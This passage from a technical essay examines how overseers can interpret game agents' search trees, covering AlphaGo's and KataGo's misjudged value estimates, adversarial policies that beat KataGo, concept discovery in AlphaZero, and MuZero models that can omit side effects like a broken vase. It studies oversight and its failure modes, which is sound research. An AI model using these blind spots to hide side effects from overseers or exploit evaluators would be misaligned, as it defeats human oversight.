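2. The value forecasts the reward the agent will collect after reaching X.
3. The search favours actions that lead to high forecasts.
4. An agent wants whatever it reliably steers towards.

Therefore, the agent wants X.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if an overseer accepts both the premise about search and the last premise. The premise about search is roughly true, although the policy prior also affects the choice. The last premise is a definition, and they can accept it without supposing that the program has feelings.

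The argument needs to compare X's value with the values of the other moves. If every available move leads to a value of 0.95, X's value gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

The value also depends on what the agent will do after X. In a game where an agent collects coins from a locked room, standing at the door with the key would have a high value because the agent will go on to open it and collect the coins. If the designers moved the coins elsewhere and retrained the agent, standing at the door would no longer have a high value. In Atari, an overseer can partly separate means from ends by following the line of play to the actions with a positive predicted reward *R*. This doesn't work in board games, where the only reward is the final result. A low value may only show that the agent handles X badly.

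A value estimate also doesn't show why a position is good or bad. Two chess positions can both have a value of 0.6, one because of an extra rook and the other because of an attack on the king. AlphaZero often gives up a lot of material for a long-term advantage, according to an interview with David Silver in Communications of the ACM. The value estimate can reflect that advantage without identifying it. With AlphaZero, an overseer can test how sensitive the estimate is to a pawn by removing the pawn, running the network again and seeing how much *v* changes, provided the altered position still resembles those from training. With MuZero, the overseer can do this only at the root, where the input is a real observation.

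The training reward may also differ from the one the designers intended. If a scoring rule accidentally rewards the wrong behaviour, the value estimate will be high when the agent is about to succeed at that behaviour, and it will look just like a forecast of the intended success. The estimate also leaves out side effects that carry no reward.

Finally, the forecast may be wrong. An agent that moves into a lost position while predicting a win is not trying to lose. If an agent assigns a high value to a line that ends badly, it may be aiming for that ending or may have failed to foresee it, and an overseer can't tell which from the value alone.

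Despite these objections, value estimates support a weaker conclusion. If actions A and B at the same root both have many visits and A has a clearly higher *Q*, the agent predicts more reward after A, and an overseer can reasonably expect it to choose A over B in similar situations.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

MuZero's value estimates can be wrong because its learned model of the game is wrong. But AlphaGo's value estimates were also wrong in a famous game, even though it searched with the exact rules of Go.

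In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the top Go player of the previous decade, and won four of them. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reported that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game four. Lee then played move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 and resigned after move 180.

During the match, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). AlphaGo played the odd-numbered moves, so it made three more, at 81, 83 and 85, before the drop. An overseer told to step in when the estimate collapsed would have done so eight moves after the mistake at move 79.

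*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, reviewed the game afterwards and became convinced that Lee's move 78 didn't work. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo may still have had a good position after that move and lost it with its reply. A forecast that assumes the agent's usual play would then have failed to account for the agent's next error.

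Game five makes the steady forecast in game four harder to interpret. Around move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, which looked like another blunder. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the game, Fan examined the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He still thought the exchange was foolish if the aim was to find the best move, but AlphaGo was not behind after it. This time the outcome matched the forecast, which passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, and Lee resigned at move 280. In both games the forecast stayed high through an apparent blunder, and an overseer could not have told from that number alone which blunder was real.

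Silver called persistent holes in AlphaGo's evaluation "delusions." *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* quotes him as saying that more reinforcement learning was the way to correct them, because a complex system has to be able to find and fix its own errors.

### A winning chess move rated at 4.9%

Leela Chess Zero has had more training than AlphaZero and plays far better. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) tested it on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position in which White can force checkmate in 15 moves. After searching 60 million nodes, Leela estimated that the first move of this mate had a 4.9% chance of winning.

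About 7.4% of those nodes, or 4.4 million, lay beyond the winning move. When Maharaj and colleagues played that move for the program and let it search from there, it found the checkmate after 5.5 million nodes. The first search may have needed only about a million more nodes on that move. The solution requires White to give up a piece while already behind in material, and the benefit appears only once the search has covered the whole sequence. Until then, nearly every node along the way looks lost, which keeps the average value low. An overseer who dismissed lines with low values would have dismissed this one, despite its millions of visits.

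Stockfish, which uses a different search method, found the checkmate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. A second program that works differently can reveal errors that you would miss by studying the first program's tree for longer.

### Lost positions that KataGo rated as won

AlphaGo's error appeared in a single game, and the chess puzzle is an artificial position, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that an opponent can deliberately cause such errors in almost every game. The attack targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and has the exact rules built in.

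Researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Human amateurs beat the adversary. It wins against KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a closed loop, rating them as safe even when the adversary is about to capture them.

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 test games. It lost 973 of 1,000 with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. It lost 41 of 50 games at a million visits per move and 36 of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

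For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then switched to predicting a loss, often just one move before the adversary captured KataGo's group. An overseer watching for a falling value would usually have had one move's warning, too late to save the stones. In some games the estimate swung back and forth before settling on a loss.

Search averages its results, which helps explain why ten million visits were not enough. Averaging cancels errors that differ from node to node, but if the network makes the same error at every node before the capture, that error remains in the average however many nodes are included. More search helps when simulations go deep enough to reveal the capture. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately, and lost less often, when it searched more.

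Checking KataGo against a similar program would be a weak safeguard. The same adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs of the same type. Those rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help, when each was using 100,000 visits per move.

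In these games, the adversary's value estimates changed more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. A large gap between the value estimates of two differently trained networks could therefore serve as a warning, even when neither estimate is reliable by itself.

### Attempts to repair KataGo's evaluation

In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network may have learned a simple method of judging whether stones are safe, which passes information between neighbouring points and is right more than 99.9% of the time. Large loops are so rare in self-play that training seldom penalized the method for failing on them. The developer was more than 70% confident that the main reason for the failure was scarce data combined with the local way convolutional networks process a board.

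From December 2022, KataGo's training started some self-play games from positions with such loops, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated KataGo, the adversary won again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table also includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, in which their institute, FAR.AI, summarises the work.

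| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on loop positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
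| KataGo after nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows show that none of the three defences had withstood a newly trained adversary by 2024. They don't form a trend, because the adversaries differ and had different amounts of training. Most of the successful adversaries still exploited loops, but one exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. That adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

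The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had already met. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that full protection might be possible with a large enough collection of attacks to train on. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck because it took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

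The vision transformer's failure is evidence against the part of the developer's explanation that blamed convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so it has little incentive to explore the positions that would expose them. Its value estimates learn to predict the results of those same games.

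## What chess experts learned from AlphaZero's search trees

Self-play left KataGo with a serious weakness, but it can also lead a program to good ideas that human players have missed. Some of those ideas appear in the search tree as lines that the program rated above the moves a person would choose. The best-documented attempt to teach them to people is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, later published in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Four of the world's strongest chess players studied lines from AlphaZero's search, and all four then chose AlphaZero's move more often than before.

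The earlier paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that have no human name. They had no labelled examples of these, so they took examples from the search tree instead.

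### Separating a preferred line from a worse one

The researchers first collected positions that AlphaZero had learned to handle only late in training. They compared two versions of the program that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61% of the points. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's own games where the two versions' networks preferred different moves.

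They then ran the search from each position and took two lines from the same tree, the one AlphaZero preferred and another with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. They discarded the pair if the two lines had similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's preference might have been arbitrary.

Next, they ran the network on every position in both lines and recorded the activations at one layer. At layer 19, one of the two layers they concentrated on, each position produces 16,384 numbers. In this method, a concept is a list of 16,384 weights, or equivalently a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The method looks for the smallest set of weights that scores the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every depth:

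$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

Here *v* is the list of weights, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred and the worse line, and *T* is the length of the lines. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the weights' sizes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. (In practice the gap has to exceed some positive margin, since a list of zeros would otherwise meet every condition.)

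Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the lines are two moves long. The preferred line gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and then (0.3, 1.1, 0.4). The worse line gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and then (0.1, 0.4, 0.6). Only the second number is higher in the preferred line at both depths, so the method puts all the weight on that activation.

A plan may also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For such plans, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the concept is weaker along the preferred line.

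With thousands of weights and only a few conditions, even meaningless directions can separate almost any two lines. Schut and colleagues therefore added more inferior lines, which branched off from the preferred line at later moves. Each added line ruled out some of the meaningless directions, but many remained, so the researchers used two filters to remove them.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

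The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each candidate, the researchers searched for prototypes, which were other positions where the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

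The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less than those trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps of self-play. However, training on prototypes also improved students' play on random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore help partly because they are good training positions in general, regardless of the concept they share.

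The second filter tested whether a concept was new relative to human games. The researchers took activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions along which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild the concept's weights from each set of directions:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

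The *u* terms are the directions, *k* is how many of them the reconstruction may use, and β and γ are the best-fitting coefficients. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than those from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

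A similar comparison had guided the choice of layers. In a sample of 17,184 positions, the activations at layer 19 spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, even though the human games were very slightly more varied at the input. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible pattern in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65% accuracy.

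The novelty score measures only what people have played, so an idea that every grandmaster understands but rarely gets to use could pass the filter.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four participants had held a world championship title, and Schut and colleagues place them in the top 0.004% of ranked players. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Each puzzle was a prototype position whose correct answer was AlphaZero's move.

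In phase 1 the grandmasters solved puzzles without help. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, taken from the search tree. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. Each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in phase 2.

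| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, but the standard error looks too small. The 13 results add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, with eight rises and two falls, so their standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence of a real improvement, but much weaker than the reported figures imply.

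The cause of the improvement is less clear. The researchers report no control group, such as grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests, although they ran that comparison with the student networks. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or just to look for stranger moves whenever a puzzle came from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. They add that uneven puzzle difficulty and overthinking may have affected the results, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

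The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, too, so they don't directly show that anyone became a better chess player.

### What the players saw in the lines

The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They also found some of the moves unnatural.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a move that follows the usual principles. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but AlphaZero's route leaves Black's pawn on h6. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six on the usual scale. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and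 White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares White to push and sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Players normally avoid losing the pawn and exposing the king, but here the push gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3, and could explain afterwards how the queen move supported the pawn push.

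Chess experts could read AlphaZero's search tree this way because every node in it is a real chess position. A grandmaster can set up the position after the queen sacrifice, try Black's best replies and judge whether White is really better, without relying on the network's evaluation. They can also put the h6 pawn back and see that the plan fails. Neither check would work on MuZero's latent states.

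Even so, the players could learn from the tree alone only that AlphaZero preferred one line to another. The researchers used the activations to determine which positions were examples of the same concept. The players did not see the weights, and the method does not describe concepts in words. The researchers wrote their own descriptions, and they concede that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles above have in common. They also mapped how the concept relates to known ones, and found links to gaining space and recapturing material.

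The study had no control group, so it can't show how much this grouping helped. The players might have improved just as much by studying a random selection of AlphaZero's lines. The answer matters to an overseer because saving a search tree is easy, while extracting concepts requires access to the network's activations and a lot of filtering.

The players saw only selected parts of the tree and had a fixed amount of time. They couldn't play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would respond, and Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement. The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and it assigns one concept to each plan, although a real plan may combine several. Google DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so outside researchers can't repeat the work on the same program.

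### Turning lines into explanations

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) also compared pairs of trajectories. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The evidence for what those features meant was mainly qualitative.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) also compares lines but does not use activations. In its method, BinProp, a language model writes short programs that each test a position for one property, such as a lead in material. BinProp keeps a property if it is more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain a move, it compares continuations that Stockfish generated after that move with those generated after a weaker one, and picks properties usually present in the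 first group and absent from the second.

They also built a test for explanations that fit by accident. In one of their examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separates the good positions from the bad ones, but has little to do with why White is better. To catch such explanations, they followed a good line and then substituted a weak move near the end, which produced a position that looks much like the good ones but lacks the advantage. They tested each explanation on new good positions, new bad positions and these near misses, and its score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

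Across eight language models, explanations averaged 0.079 on this scale without BinProp and 0.235 with it. The best model reached 0.296 in chess and 0.314 in Go, where KataGo supplied the evaluations. These are large improvements, but at a score of 0.3, a typical explanation still fails on most positions in at least one group. Anyone who compares two lines in a search tree by eye can also misidentify the reason for a choice, because the lines will differ in many ways that did not affect it.

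Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations with and without BinProp, and preferred those with BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev also note that their score measures whether an idea distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine used it.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero and trained it to answer questions about the board from Leela's activations. They then improved the model with a procedure similar to the backup step in tree search, but with text instead of numbers. The model wrote an analysis of the position after each of its best candidate moves, combined these into an explanation of the current position, and was trained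 on the result. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster at fast online chess. Language models rated its explanations nearly as coherent as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model. Strong moves and coherent prose make an explanation useful to a student, but they don't show that it gives the real reason for the move.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.3, answer questions from a saved tree. The tree came from a simple game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, and the search did not use AlphaZero's network. If a question concerns an action that the search barely tried, the system runs more simulations from that node before answering. This addresses one of the main problems with visit counts,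 because an overseer who asks about a neglected action gets new evidence instead of a guess.

The language model's answers to 15 of 21 test questions mentioned all the evidence that Lu and colleagues checked for, but they didn't check whether the answers were consistent. In their published sample answer, the model explains why the agent went left instead of down, and gives the risk of going down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. The risk of going left was 58.4%, so left was the safer choice only if the second figure is correct.

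## What a node in MuZero's tree stands for

Each node in AlphaZero's tree is a position that chess experts could set up on a board, so they could study its lines. A node in MuZero's tree is a latent state, which Schrittwieser and colleagues say has no environment semantics. The agent can learn any rules for how one latent state follows another, as long as they help it plan accurately. A node therefore stands for a set of predictions about future rewards and the agent's own choices. It may also describe a situation in the world, but a model can support perfect planning even if its nodes do not.

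### Value equivalence

The theory behind this claim compares models by an operation called the Bellman update. Take any policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to every state. The update replaces the number at state *s* with

$$T_\pi v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for action *a*, *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that state *s′* follows, and γ is the discount. The new number is the expected reward from the agent's next action plus the discounted average of the old numbers at the states that may follow. Repeating the update turns any starting function into the true value of π, so many planning methods rely on it.

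A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it has its own update, written $\tilde T$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), call a model value equivalent to the world for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

$$\tilde T_\pi v=T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V$$

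The definition compares only the results of the updates. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and *v* is 0 at X and 10 at Y. A model that predicts the action always leads to a third state, Z, where *v* is 5, still gives the correct update, even though the action never leads to Z in reality. A second function that is 1 at X and Y but 0 at Z would expose the error, because its true average is 1 and the model's is 0.

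Each independent policy or function added to the test can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the test includes all policies and all functions, only a perfect model passes. For a world with 10 states and 4 actions, their bound on how much the passing models can still vary reaches zero only with four independent policies and ten independent functions. With fewer policies than actions, the effects of some actions stay undetermined no matter how many functions the test includes.

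Designers accept such errors because a small model can't represent everything. The 2020 paper compared models trained to predict the next state with models trained to be value equivalent, limiting the capacity of both, on two small games and on balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits. An overseer may therefore find that a model leaves out parts of the world because doing so helps the agent earn reward.

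### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), drops the arbitrary functions and asks only about true values. A model is *proper* value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the world:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

Many models can pass this test even when Π contains every policy. The agent loses no reward by planning with any of them, because a policy optimal in such a model is also optimal in the world.

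Grimm and colleagues took one of these models for Four Rooms, a small grid world, and plotted the paths that the grid's optimal policy would follow in the model. Many of the steps were diagonal, which the real grid does not allow. Every policy still has the right value because the model's errors balance out. Each state in this model is a known cell of the grid, so an overseer could name the cell at every node and still end up with an impossible route.

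The 2021 paper also connects this property to MuZero, using a simplified version of its loss:

$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_k)\big)^2+\big(u_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_k)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the latent state after *k* imagined steps, *V* is the value target and *u* is the observed reward. The functions $v$ and $\tilde r$ are the network's predictions of value and reward. The researchers proved that, for some constant *C*,

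$$C\;\mathbb{E}[\ell]\ \ge\ \big\lVert v_\pi-\tilde T_\pi^{K}v_\pi\big\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side starts from the true value of the agent's policy π, applies the model's update *K* times and measures the distance between the result and the starting value. If the distance is zero, the model is proper value equivalent for π. The proof first uses the fact that the average squared error on individual outcomes is at least as large as the squared error of the averages. It then adds up the reward and value errors along the imagined path to bound the distance. Reducing MuZero's loss therefore pushes its model towards proper value equivalence.

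The result has several limits. The simplified loss omits the policy term and treats the search's value as the network's own estimate. The proof also assumes that the value estimate is not far worse in rarely visited states than in common ones. Finally, the constant *C* is large. With MuZero's Atari settings (a discount of 0.997, ten-step targets and *K* = 5), it is at least 4,700, so an average loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the movement is below about 7.

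The bound also covers only the agent's current policy, whereas guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by also training MuZero on the values of stored past policies, which slightly raised its median score across 57 Atari games.

Both papers assume that the agent is given the states. MuZero has to construct its own states from observations, and this step can also lose information.

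### A vase that the model can forget

For example, a courier robot might have two routes to its customer. One goes through a hall, where the robot always knocks over a vase, and the other crosses a porch. Both take two steps and earn 10 points on arrival. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

| Situation | Reward for the next step | Value | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 9 | intact |
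| In the hall | 10 | 10 | broken |
| On the porch | 10 | 10 | intact |
| At the customer's door, via the hall | 0 | 0 | broken |
| At the customer's door, via the porch | 0 | 0 | intact |

A model that tracks only the robot's position predicts every reward and value in the table correctly. It would also correctly predict the value of any other policy, because rewards in this task depend only on position. The model is therefore proper value equivalent for all policies. The two end states require identical predictions, so the model may represent them with the same latent state. An overseer who compared the ends of the two branches would then find the same numbers, even though the vase is broken in only one of them.

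The hall and the porch could also share a latent state, since the robot's next action is "forward" in both places and earns the same reward. Only the label on the first action would then distinguish the routes.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a state has two parts, *x* and *y*, and the values depend on *x* alone, a proper value-equivalent model may give *y* any dynamics. They have in mind features such as the background of an image, but the vase also fits. A model could track the vase and predict that it mends itself, and the agent would plan just as well.

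Suppose the customer now inspects the hall one step after the delivery and deducts 4 points if the vase is broken. The two end states have values of −4 and 0, so a model that gives both the same latent state must get at least one value wrong. If the robot instead lost the points when the vase broke, the model would have to predict the loss on the step into the hall, but its later latent states would not need to record whether the vase was broken.

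MuZero's loss allows the network to leave the vase out of its latent state but does not require it to. If the vase appears in the robot's camera image, the representation network may well encode it. Only the penalty on large weights and the network's limited capacity discourage this, and a latent state of 9,216 numbers, as in Atari, has ample space for the information. Researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what it kept, for example by training a decoder on its latent states.

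Several of MuZero's successors add a training term that gives latent states a closer link to observations. As Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, this term penalizes the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the encoding of the observation that actually came next:

$$\big\lVert \hat f(\varphi(x))-\varphi(x')\big\rVert^2$$

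Here φ is the representation network, $\hat f$ is the dynamics network, and *x* and *x′* are successive observations. The term helps the model learn meaningful transitions before its value estimates are accurate, for instance when rewards are rare. It makes imagined states agree with encoded ones, but it does not determine what the encoding contains. If φ gives the same vector for a broken vase and an intact one, the term can still be zero.

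### Nodes that follow a chance event

Chance makes nodes harder to interpret, even if the representation network keeps every detail. The original MuZero has a deterministic dynamics network, so each action leads to exactly one node. Suppose the robot earns 10 points if the customer is home, which is true half the time, and nothing otherwise. The node after "ring the bell" should have a value of 5, although neither real outcome is worth 5.

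Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can still predict the correct average value one step ahead if the states form a continuum and the values and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough. In their setting, each latent state encodes exactly one real state. The model can therefore predict the encoding of another situation that happens to be worth 5, such as one where the robot is about to make a smaller delivery. An overseer with a perfect decoder would see a clear picture of a real situation that could not follow from the action.

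The added training term changes the best deterministic prediction to the average of the possible encodings. This doesn't solve the problem, because the average of "at home" and "out" may not encode any situation. The value computed from that average is guaranteed to be right only if the value function is affine (linear plus a constant) in the encoding.

A stochastic model could represent the two outcomes separately, but MuZero's loss is biased for training such a model. Voelcker and colleagues show, for a closely related one-step loss, that the expected loss equals the intended error plus the variance of the model's predicted values. Training therefore favours models whose outcomes differ less in value than the real ones do. The researchers propose subtracting an estimate of the variance from the loss. Without a correction, an overseer who searched the tree for rare bad outcomes could find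 them understated.

### The argument against reading nodes as world states

The argument's premise is that training shapes a latent state only through predictions of reward, value and policy. This is true of the original MuZero, apart from the penalty on large weights, but not of successors with the added term. The vase example still works for those successors.

The argument also depends on the premise that if the correct predictions for two situations are the same after every sequence of actions, the loss does not train the network to distinguish them. This follows from the form of the loss. In practice, the loss constrains the network even less, because it covers only five imagined steps at a time, along actions that the agent actually took.

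The remaining premise is that some of these neglected differences matter to the overseer, which depends on the task. They are less likely to matter in chess, where almost everything on the board can affect the result, than for a courier robot, which works among people and property that may not affect its reward.

If all three premises hold, an overseer who knows only how the agent was trained can't assume that a node records the differences that matter, though it may still record them. The overseer might still be able to find the true state by other means, or choose a task demanding enough that the model has to represent that state.

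### Replaying a branch in a simulator

The actions on each branch are ones the agent could try in the world, whatever the latent states encode. An overseer with a trusted simulator of a deterministic world can therefore see where a branch leads without interpreting any latent states, by starting the simulator from the present state and applying the actions in order. For the courier robot, replaying "hall, forward" shows a broken vase at the end.

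Replaying MuZero's search tree in the simulator takes little computation. A search of 50 simulations adds at most 50 nodes, so an overseer who saves the simulator's state at each node can replay the whole tree in at most 50 steps. In Atari, where the agent repeats each chosen action four times, that is up to 200 frames.

Such a simulator may be fast enough to check lines from MuZero's tree even if it is too slow for the agent to plan with it using AlphaZero's search. An 800-simulation search needs up to 800 transitions for every move, whereas replaying one favoured line of ten actions needs ten.

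The simulator has to include whatever the overseer cares about. If it tracks only the robot's position, it leaves out the same things the model does. It also needs the correct starting state, which the robot's sensors may not reveal. If there is a second vase behind a closed door, the replay will be wrong unless someone adds the vase to the simulator's starting state.

The method works less well when chance is involved, because the same list of actions can lead to different results. A ten-step branch with two possible outcomes at each step has 1,024 possible histories, so an overseer would have to sample them and could miss a rare disaster. In a two-player game, the branch also includes the opponent's replies, which are only predictions from the search.

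Replaying a branch in the simulator shows what the actions would do, which may differ from what the agent's model predicted. If the replay ends with a broken vase, the overseer has good reason to stop the robot but no evidence that the model represented the breakage. The overseer can test the model by comparing the simulator's rewards with the predicted rewards stored on the branch. If they differ, the model was wrong there, and such errors are common for actions the agent rarely takes. Matching rewards show only that the model predicted the rewards correctly, which is also true of the model that leaves out the vase.

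The agent may not follow the branch, because it commits only to the first action and then searches again. Replaying the favoured line therefore forecasts the agent's behaviour, most reliably for the first step.

### Tasks that force the model to track the state

If rewards and values depend on enough of the world, a model that predicts them all may have to contain the world's state. Grimm and colleagues give this idea some support. Of the five value-equivalent methods they compare, they identify MuZero as the only one that trains on both many policies and many functions, because its policy predictions also count as functions. They suggest that this may be nearly enough to cover what planning requires in complex environments. In chess, for example, a network needs some information about where a knight is to predict sensible moves for it.

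Researchers have proved a result of this kind for linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard problem in engineering. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented the case in *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero*, and Part II of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full treatment. The world follows the equations

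$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Ba_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+e_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^{\top}Qx_t+a_t^{\top}Ra_t$$

The agent can't see the state *x*, only the sensor readings *y*. It chooses actions *a* and incurs a cost *c*, which serves as a negative reward. The terms *w* and *e* are random noise, and the capital letters are fixed matrices.

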